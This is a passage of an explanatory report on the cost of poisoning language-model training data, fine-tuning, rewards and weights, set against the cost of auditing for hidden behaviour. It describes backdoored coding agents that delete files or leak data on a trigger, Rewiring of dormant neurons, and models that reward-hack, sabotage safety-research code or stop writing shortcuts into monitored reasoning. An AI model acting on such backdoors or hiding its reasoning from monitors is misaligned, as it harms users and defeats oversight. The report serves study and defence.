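The other weakness was in Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if volunteers undo it an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker who predicted the snapshot times could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other language editions they studied, the share ranged from about 1% to 25%. They add that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would keep the real figures well below these.

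The weakness in image datasets is partly fixed. Six of the datasets now publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) for each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to reject images that don't match. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem. Carlini and colleagues report that they proposed defences, but they don't report that Wikipedia adopted any.

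Neither buying domains nor editing Wikipedia can corrupt much of a language model's training text. Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so someone who buys a domain after a page is archived can't alter the stored copy. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of them.

### From a comment box to a training set

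Those shares come from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied a way into ordinary web pages. Many sites let visitors post comments, and a crawler that copies the page copies the comments too. The researchers estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three terms:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

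For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

The second term concerns the software that extracts plain text from a page's code and drops menus, buttons and other clutter. To avoid tampering with real sites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with short question-and-answer texts of their own. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted texts.

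They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A language check kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves 5.5%. Altogether:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The planted text made little difference to whether a page passed the filters, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the same filters. These filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. That would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones the filters had removed.

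The 3.4% is the weakest of the three figures because it counts pages that show comments, including those where a stranger can't post one. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. If only those are open to an attacker, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. Saved pages also don't show every defence against automated posting, and a moderator may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues drew their sample from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, while a real attacker has to post first, and the crawler may not visit afterwards. Other developers' crawlers and filters may be stricter or looser than the ones in this study.

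Online advertisements don't work as a route into training data, though they look even easier to use because anyone can pay to place one on thousands of pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages. Almost all the slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

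### How many comments an attacker would have to post

If a crawled page has a 0.13% chance of being included in the training set, an attacker would need to place corrupted text on about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 documents included. Including the 500,000 documents used in the strongest agent attack would take about 370 million pages.

These totals overstate the work because they include the 96.6% of pages with no comments, which a program can skip with almost no effort. Most of the effort is in posting, and a comment that appears on a crawled page has about a 4% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055). At that rate, getting 250 documents included takes about 6,300 posts.

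But Graf and colleagues' comments averaged only 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents that made models produce gibberish in the poisoning experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker needs over 30 comments to match each document. Nobody has established which of the two matters, so the table covers both cases. The last column assumes that writing and posting each comment costs one cent.

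| Attack | Comments in training set | Crawled pages tried | Comments posted | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, same number of documents | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 | $63 |
| Gibberish, same number of tokens | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 | $2,100 |
| Hijacked agent, same number of documents | 500,000 | 370 million | 13 million | $130,000 |
| Hijacked agent, same number of tokens | 2 million | 1.5 billion | 51 million | $510,000 |

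Placing text for the gibberish backdoor would still be cheap if each comment cost ten times the estimate. Hijacking an agent is harder, and the main obstacle may be finding enough pages rather than money. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each monthly release of Common Crawl at roughly 2 billion pages. If 3.4% of them have comments and 23% of those take posts without an account, only about 15 million pages are open. The attacker would have to post on most of them or spread the campaign over many months. Writing longer comments, or several on the same page, would reduce the number of pages needed, but moderators would be more likely to notice them.

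The minimum number of corrupted documents needed to hijack an agent is still unknown. If a few thousand well-chosen documents were enough, the cost would fall towards that of the gibberish attack.

None of the three probabilities depends on the size of the model or its training set. If the number of documents needed for a given backdoor stays constant as models grow, the cost of placing them should stay constant too, unless developers tighten their filters. Placing documents through comments is therefore consistent with the argument that the gap between the cost of corruption and the cost of auditing is widening, though the attack initially costs more than the cost of writing 250 documents suggests.

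### What rewriting and fine-tuning remove

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, so any poison must also survive the rephrasing. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had one of OpenAI's smaller models rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed nearly all of the crude kinds of corrupted text. The random characters used in the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful answer survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents, and text without its trigger can't teach a backdoor. One-sided claims, such as that one car maker is better than another, survived in 65.3% of documents.

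If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would therefore need about 530,000 comments, instead of 6,300, to get 250 gibberish documents into the training data. A propagandist with a plausible claim would need only about 9,700. A rewriting model is also probably less likely to remove the ordinary file path in Hu and colleagues' agent attack than a rare string, but nobody has tested this.

Fluent claims survive best, so Graf and colleagues used them to test whether comments included in training data change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two sentences that differed only in which company they favoured. An unbiased model would assign the higher probability to the sentence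 favouring the attacker's company about half the time. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on clean conversations and safety examples.

At the highest dose, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The remaining effect in the largest model may be partly noise, because it was about the same at all three doses (2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points) even though the highest dose was a hundred times the lowest. When the poisoned text had no question-and-answer labels and read most like an ordinary comment, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

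This is better news for developers than the earlier finding that larger models learn poison faster. Before fine-tuning, the results at the lowest dose agree with that finding, since the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. However, the larger models trained on more text, so the same poisoned share exposed them to more poisoned tokens. The largest model had seen about 20 times as many as the smallest by the end of training, yet it still lost more of the effect during fine-tuning.

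It is less clear why fine-tuning removed so much of the effect, since none of the clean conversations aimed to correct opinions about aircraft makers. An opinion without a trigger may be easier to disturb because it affects the model's ordinary answers, which further training keeps adjusting. A backdoor, by contrast, stays dormant while the model trains on clean examples. Zhang and colleagues found a measurable bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, so the effect does not necessarily disappear as models grow.

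### Medical misinformation for five dollars

The best-known price for corrupting a language model comes from a study of medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The misinformation came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The quoted passage doesn't make clear whether the increase was relative or in percentage points, which would be much larger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the harm appeared in response to adversarial prompts, while the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

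The $5 covered only the writing of the articles, which Alber and colleagues inserted into the training data themselves. Most of what people host online never reaches a training set, although Futurism repeats the researchers' view that an attacker would only need to "host harmful information online". An attacker who had to deliver the same million tokens in 50-token comments would need 20,000 of them to get in, which means posting about 500,000. At one cent per comment, that comes to $5,000, which is a thousand times the published price but an amount many organisations could still afford.

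For a larger model, the researchers calculated that they would need 40,000 articles costing under $100, as TechSpot reports. The model was Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens. The figure comes from applying the same 0.001% to a training set 20 times as large:

2,000,000,000,000 × 0.001% = 20 million tokens

20 million ÷ 500 tokens per article = 40,000 articles

The calculation assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the training text. If it needs a fixed number of documents instead, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, 2,000 articles might also be enough for the larger model. Nobody has tested this for misinformation, which differs from a backdoor because the training text also contains accurate information about vaccines that counteracts the false articles, whereas nothing in it counteracts a made-up trigger.

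### Training and retrieval

Several groups already publish material meant to influence AI systems. Evidence that they succeed is easy to misread, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training, which changes the model's weights, or found it by searching the web after the user asked, which is called *retrieval*. A page containing a false claim can affect retrieval as soon as a search engine lists it, even if the page is never in a training set. The company that runs the chatbot can stop this by blocking the site.

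The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the chatbots of ten leading companies and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about 33% of the time. The test can't show that the network's articles were in the models' training data. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, as a chatbot does with pages it has just looked up. But Gizmodo reported the result as a finding that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated into the 10 largest AI models".

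Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim to flag it. In April 2025 they ran their own test, giving four chatbots 13 prompts based on claims from the network, several times each and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to back up the claim.

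Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. Their results are evidence against a large effect on everyday answers, but weaker evidence about whether training was affected. The researchers reasoned that a manipulated model would cite Pravda across all kinds of questions, but poisoned training data could just as well affect answers mainly on obscure topics, where little other text contradicts it. A campaign can also create its own data void by inventing a story that nobody else covers.

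More recent tests have found much higher rates, again through search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. GDI chose questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which is probably why its figure is so far above 5%. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 election, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve their sources.

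DFRLab looked for traces in training data by searching Common Crawl, which held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count is far more than 250, and the network controls all the text on its pages, unlike someone who comments on another person's page. But the pages are on known domains, so a developer can exclude them all with a short blocklist.

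DFRLab then tested whether a large open model had memorised propaganda. It gave the 405-billion-weight base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. The model reproduced almost all of an article about Ukrainian laboratories from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had also visited websites belonging to Glassbridge, a pro-China network, but the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text because those pages load their articles with code that the crawler doesn't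 run.

The RT result is evidence about the model's weights, because the model had no search engine. It shows that the model learned the text, but not that the text changed its usual answers about Ukraine. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret, since a model can learn something from an article without being able to recite it. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it means that some propaganda got in, but the investigation does not show that a campaign aimed at AI training has changed what a model tells people.

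For other campaigns, the only evidence so far is of intent. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency describe plans for imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The stated aim was to influence both search engines and chatbots. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

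TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a loose movement of activists who want to make AI systems less useful by feeding them corrupted material. The article presents this outcome as possible, not as something that has already happened. Rewriting removes random nonsense more thoroughly than other kinds of poison, so activists who want an effect would have to write plausible falsehoods, which could also mislead human readers.

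### State media in the weights

The best evidence that published text has shifted the weights of real models comes from research on state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is 3.1 million documents, about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

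Commercial models had memorised some of this material. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This shows directly that the documents changed the model's weights, but they came at the very end of training, where they probably had more influence than the same number scattered through trillions of tokens. For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Nine annotators compared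 answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Text by independent Chinese speakers, or the companies' own adjustments, could account for some of that difference.

A government that controls a national press has spent heavily on it over decades, mostly to reach human readers. Using that press to influence AI models costs the government almost nothing extra, but an outsider with $60 can't copy the method.

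Influencing a model may cost much less in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could also more easily saturate the available text in such a language, which puts groups that train non-English models at particular risk.

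## Corrupting fine-tuning data, rewards and released weights

Most corrupted text posted on the web never reaches a model's training data, because crawlers miss it or filters remove it. Attackers who can supply fine-tuning data, score a model's answers or edit its weights bypass the crawlers and filters. Their costs depend mostly on how they get access and what they want the corrupted model to do.

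### Fine-tuning through a provider

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its chat models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) soon showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers could undo the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on them cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of 330 harmful test instructions that the model fully complied with from about 2% to almost 90%.

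The damage was about as cheap to find as to cause, since anyone who gave the model the same 330 instructions would have seen it at once. But Qi and colleagues also trained a version with a backdoor, which refused ordinary harmful requests and complied when the requests included a trigger. That model would have looked safe on the same test. So the trigger, rather than the low price of fine-tuning alone, made the damage cost more to find than to cause.

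OpenAI screened customers' training data with automatic moderation, which catches openly harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples with no harmful content could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack using a dataset in which every example looked innocuous. The resulting version of GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and neither inspection of the data nor safety tests of the finished model detected the attack. Bowen and colleagues also taught GPT models harmful behaviours despite the moderation.

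These safeguards seem to have raised the skill an attack requires more than its price. Attacks can also be traced to the customer, because the provider holds the training data and the customer's payment details. The customer corrupts only a private copy of the model, so the people at risk are the users of whatever product the customer builds on it.

### Altering a model that anyone can download

An attacker can alter an open-weight model without going through its provider. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, altered one so that it wrote vulnerable code. Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that this took her about an hour and cost under $100.

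Paxton-Fear described the test in posts on X, and SecurityLab's *Доверяете код от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the steps. She first checked whether fine-tuning could change the model's coding style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to teach it a security flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw appeared regularly in its code, including in answers to new kinds of request and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones, which agrees with most of what Bowen and colleagues found.

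The test is good evidence of what it costs to change a model, but weaker evidence of what it costs to find the change. SecurityLab calls the result a backdoor but doesn't give a success rate, a false alarm rate or a condition that triggers the flaw. If the model writes vulnerable code for everyone, running an ordinary code scanner on a few dozen of its answers might well reveal the problem. A flaw that appears only for certain users or projects would cost an auditor more to find.

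Others have built backdoors that are triggered by the subject of the work. SecurityLab also describes a model by David Kaplan, who heads AI security research at the company Origin. When the user was working on drug development, the model stole data and sent it out through an email tool without telling the user. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor whose trigger is the codebase that a file comes from. A tester who tries odd strings of characters won't come across either trigger.

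An attacker who can write to the stored weights may not need to train the model. Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor called Lazarus by editing fewer than ten "dormant" neurons, which rarely activate (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The edited neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, the trigger was a change of date during a routine task. Under NIST's definitions, this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning because it involves no training signal. Even the most careful inspection of the training data would not detect it.

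The edit itself costs very little, but the attacker needs a way in, such as a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that leading AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. Pogorelec reports that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights a little almost everywhere, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places. A company that can get a trusted copy of the original can therefore check for this attack cheaply. The comparison is much less useful for detecting a backdoor installed by fine-tuning, because an honest publisher's fine-tuned model would also show changes throughout the network.

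Sites that host models scan them for malicious code, because some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. Criminals have exploited this. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the safer formats and scanners that followed address only that danger and don't examine what a model does once it is running. Hugging Face, a popular hosting site, also lets publishers sign their models, which helps downloaders check where a file came from. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, says that few publishers do this and that no standard integrity check works across sites. A signature would in any case confirm only who published the model, and the publisher may be the attacker.

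In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who builds the model, controls all of its training and uses a backdoor to make it speak well or badly of a chosen subject. Across more than a thousand evaluations, the backdoors worked, though negative bias was easier to implant than positive. The researchers also tested two ways of removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more evenly from layer to layer. The other runs a second, trusted model alongside it and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. Both weakened the backdoors, but either made the model much less useful or required a lot of extra computing.

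A cautious user could apply this kind of removal to every downloaded model without first searching for triggers. That means doing the work even on clean models, and the second method also requires a trusted model of similar ability, which the user might simply use instead.

### Poisoned coding agents

Corrupting a model is probably most damaging when the model can run commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a November post by Microsoft's security teams, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make coding agents execute an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured an attack of this type in *Kerkoporta*, a paper that shares three authors with the post.

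The attacker in the paper fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and then has no control over who uses it or how. The trigger reaches the agent in material that a tool returns during a harmless task. The agent then issues a command that the surrounding software carries out like any other. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked what the user typed or opened the machine to remote control.

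Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on conversations from about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They then tested the models on five public code projects not used in training. A trial succeeded if the command ran and had its intended effect.

| Poisoned share of the fine-tuning data | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 33% to 63% |
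| 50% | 84% to 95% |

The two higher rows give the range over both models and all three harmful commands. The zero comes from tests with only one of the commands. On tasks like those in the training data, the same backdoors already worked 86% to 100% of the time at the 25% share, which means that much of the extra poison served to make the behaviour carry over to new projects.

These shares are far larger than the 0.00016% that made a 13-billion-weight model write gibberish. AISLE cites a backdoor in a code-writing model that took about 20 examples out of 450,000. The gap is smaller in numbers of examples. If the shares refer to the roughly 2,400 tasks, 10% is 240 poisoned conversations, 25% is 600 and 50% is 1,200. Those counts are close to the ones in SilentCall, where credential-stealing agents needed at least 750 poisoned conversations and usually 1,000 or more.

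It matters a good deal whether an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples or on their share of the dataset. A contractor who writes one example in fifty could never reach a 25% share, but might well supply 1,200 conversations to a large dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number determines whether simple fine-tuning backdoors succeed. Syros and colleagues drew their mixtures from a single corpus, so the number and the share rose together and their effects can't be separated. The distinction doesn't matter to a model's publisher, who can use any mixture.

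The first round of training made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so hiding the damage took a second round. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the first round. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then raised it to 35.6%, so someone choosing by that score would have picked the poisoned model over the clean one. The backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% during those twelve steps.

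The larger model didn't recover as well. After 22 steps it still scored 36.5% against 40.9% for its clean version, and 47.3% against 54.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Syros and colleagues attribute most of the gap to runs that hit the time limit. Without those runs, the model matched or beat the clean one on the first test and came within about a point on the second. But a customer looking at scores that include those runs would see a worse model and have at least some reason to ask questions.

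The first stage ran on one data-centre chip and the second on four. The paper doesn't report the cost. For comparison, each SilentCall run took 25 minutes on four chips, which comes to $5 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The skilled work of preparing the data probably costs more than the computing. Even so, this is a far smaller undertaking than the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues, whose strong result used about 500,000 documents and left the developer to do the rest of the training.

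The most awkward result for an auditor is that a model's response to a trigger can depend on the software around the model. Syros and colleagues trained one version to respond to the trigger only inside a particular agent program. It did so in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger, but never in a different program with the same trigger present. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would have passed the model if they had tested it in the wrong program.

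The one clue to the attack was that the backdoored models acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, so a person or monitoring program reading that reasoning had a chance to notice.

### Poisoned preferences and rewards

A worker hired to compare answers for preference training can corrupt it by choosing the wrong ones, without writing any bad text. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their hostile worker chooses the harmful answer whenever the request contains a trigger and judges honestly otherwise. The reward model learns from these choices to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning then passes this preference on to the language model.

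The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the language model. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered requests from 75% to 44%, which is worse than chance. Getting the behaviour reliably into the language model took at least 5%, or 5,000 wrong choices in a set of 100,000 comparisons. At an assumed 50 comparisons an hour, one person would need 100 hours, and the developer would be paying their wages. A developer who gives some pairs to several workers would notice if one of them kept disagreeing with the rest, but the disagreements would appear only on requests that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr reported the share of comparisons that must be corrupted, so their result doesn't show whether a larger set of honest comparisons would protect the model.

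An error in the reward can spread much further than a bad document. The model trains on each document once or a few times, and 250 bad documents remain 250 however long the training lasts. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces the answers that it learns from. If a faulty test gives full marks to a shortcut, the model becomes more likely to use the shortcut each time it does so, and it generates more and more examples of the mistake.

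A simple calculation shows how fast this can go. Suppose each update multiplies the odds that the model takes the shortcut by a constant *k*. After *t* updates:

odds of taking the shortcut = *k*^*t* × odds at the start

With *k* = 1.05 and a shortcut that starts in one answer out of 10,000, the share of answers using the shortcut is about 1.3% after 100 updates and 63% after 200. In real training, *k* would not stay constant. But the initial error can be one wrong line in a grading program, and someone who can edit that line doesn't need to plant any documents.

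This kind of growth requires the model to encounter the shortcut during training. A fault that gives reward only when a secret trigger is present will not spread unless the trigger appears in the training tasks, which may partly explain why Rando and Tramèr's backdoor was hard to pass on. Errors with no trigger spread best, and they should be visible in ordinary use, though this depends on what else the training changes.

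### Corruption that nobody intended

A training signal can also go wrong without an attacker. For example, a developer who wants to discourage shortcuts might mistakenly apply the penalty to the model's written reasoning instead of its actions. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second option keeps whatever score the shortcut earned.

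Such a mistake would cost no extra money and could make the model harder to audit. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the cheapest checks, and it showed some promise against the poisoned coding agents. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved. The developer would also have to measure the model's behavior to find out whether it had stopped taking shortcuts.

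Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning to do from the training data, according to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's disclosures.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour almost everywhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment* in a 2025 paper of the same title. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then produced malicious advice, deceptive answers and claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open Qwen model for coding, according to the abstract, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) reproduces. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only in the presence of a trigger, the wider misbehaviour also appeared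 only with the trigger.

A faulty reward can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where such cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. To an auditor, this looks much like a backdoor triggered by using the model as an agent, except that nobody chose the trigger. The researchers made the cheating more likely by supplying the descriptions, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen without them.

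*Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers on what they call "weird generalization", in which the training data contains even less for a filter to detect. In one experiment, training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. In another, training on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless and insufficient to identify him on its own, led a model to adopt his persona. The researchers also produced a backdoor whose trigger and bad behaviour were both absent from the training data. The model inferred them from a pattern in harmless examples.

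A filter that judges one example at a time would pass every item in those sets. Someone reading all 90 facts together might see the pattern, but that is slower, and the reader has to know which 90 to compare. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can even pass traits to another model through generated data that looks unrelated to those traits.

These effects make it harder to say what counts as corrupted data. An attacker would struggle to use them for a specific goal. Betley and colleagues found them by experiment, and a person who wants a model to steal passwords from one company would have trouble producing that behavior by training it on bird names. The greater danger is probably to honest developers, who can produce a bad model from data that they have read and approved.

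### What each corrupter pays

The costs below cover computing, text and posting, but not skilled labour. The range for web authors is the earlier estimate for comment campaigns, which runs from making a model produce gibberish to hijacking an agent.

| Corrupter | Can change | Money needed | Most likely way to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | A little of the pretraining text | About $60 to $510,000 | Moderators and filters, though tracing the author is hard |
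| Fine-tuning customer | A private copy of the model | Under $1 to weaken refusals | The provider screens the data and knows the customer |
| Data contractor | Example answers or comparisons | None, since the work is paid | Other workers disagree, and the contractor is on record |
| Insider | Data, rewards or weights | Close to none | Access logs and colleagues |
| Republisher of weights | Anything in the published copy | About $5 to $100 per run | Users notice, or compare it with the original |
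| Intruder in weight storage | A few neurons are enough | The cost of the break-in | Comparison with the original weights |
| Nobody (an accident) | Data or rewards | None | The developer's own measurements |

The last column is mostly judgement, because there is little evidence to base it on. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, and that the industry has no reliable way to detect it. Semgrep sells security tools and has an interest in people worrying about this, but whatever its motives, a low number of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have found any others.

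These attackers differ far more in how many users they can reach than in how much money they need. An ordinary salary would cover any of the attacks except the more ambitious web campaigns and perhaps the break-in. Someone who republishes a model has to compete with the free original, while the work of a contractor or an insider at a large developer ends up in a model with millions of users. However, a developer that keeps good records can trace that work back to the contractor or insider years later.

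## How much testing it takes to show that a behaviour is absent

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to give a model many prompts and check what it does. One reproducible bad answer proves that the behaviour exists, but proving by testing alone that it never appears would mean trying every possible prompt. Even trying each prompt once would not be enough for most models, because they choose their words partly at random. A finite number of clean tests can still put an upper limit on how often the behaviour appears.

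### The price of an upper limit

Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* on a prompt drawn at random from some large pool. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the auditor needs enough tests that an all-clean result would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were *p*:

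(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a rate of one in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 tests.

The table assumes that each test produces 500 tokens at $10 per million, the price assumed earlier for writing poisoned text, so each test costs half a cent.

| Upper limit on the rate | Clean tests needed | Cost |
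|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $15,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $15 million |

A person or another model also has to read every answer, and if that reader recognises only half of the bad ones, the audit needs twice as many tests. Agents cost far more to test. If each task takes 50,000 tokens, an audit for a one-in-a-million behaviour costs $1.5 million.

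Raising the confidence level adds comparatively few tests, since 99% takes about 4.6/*p* tests and 95% takes about 3/*p*. The 95% means that if the rate were *p* or higher, the tests would produce a bad answer at least 95% of the time. Neither percentage is the probability that the model is clean.

A limit of one bad answer in a million still allows many bad answers in real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. A model that handles 2 billion prompts a day and fails at this rate would give 2,000 bad answers a day, yet it would still have a 5% chance of passing the $15,000 audit.

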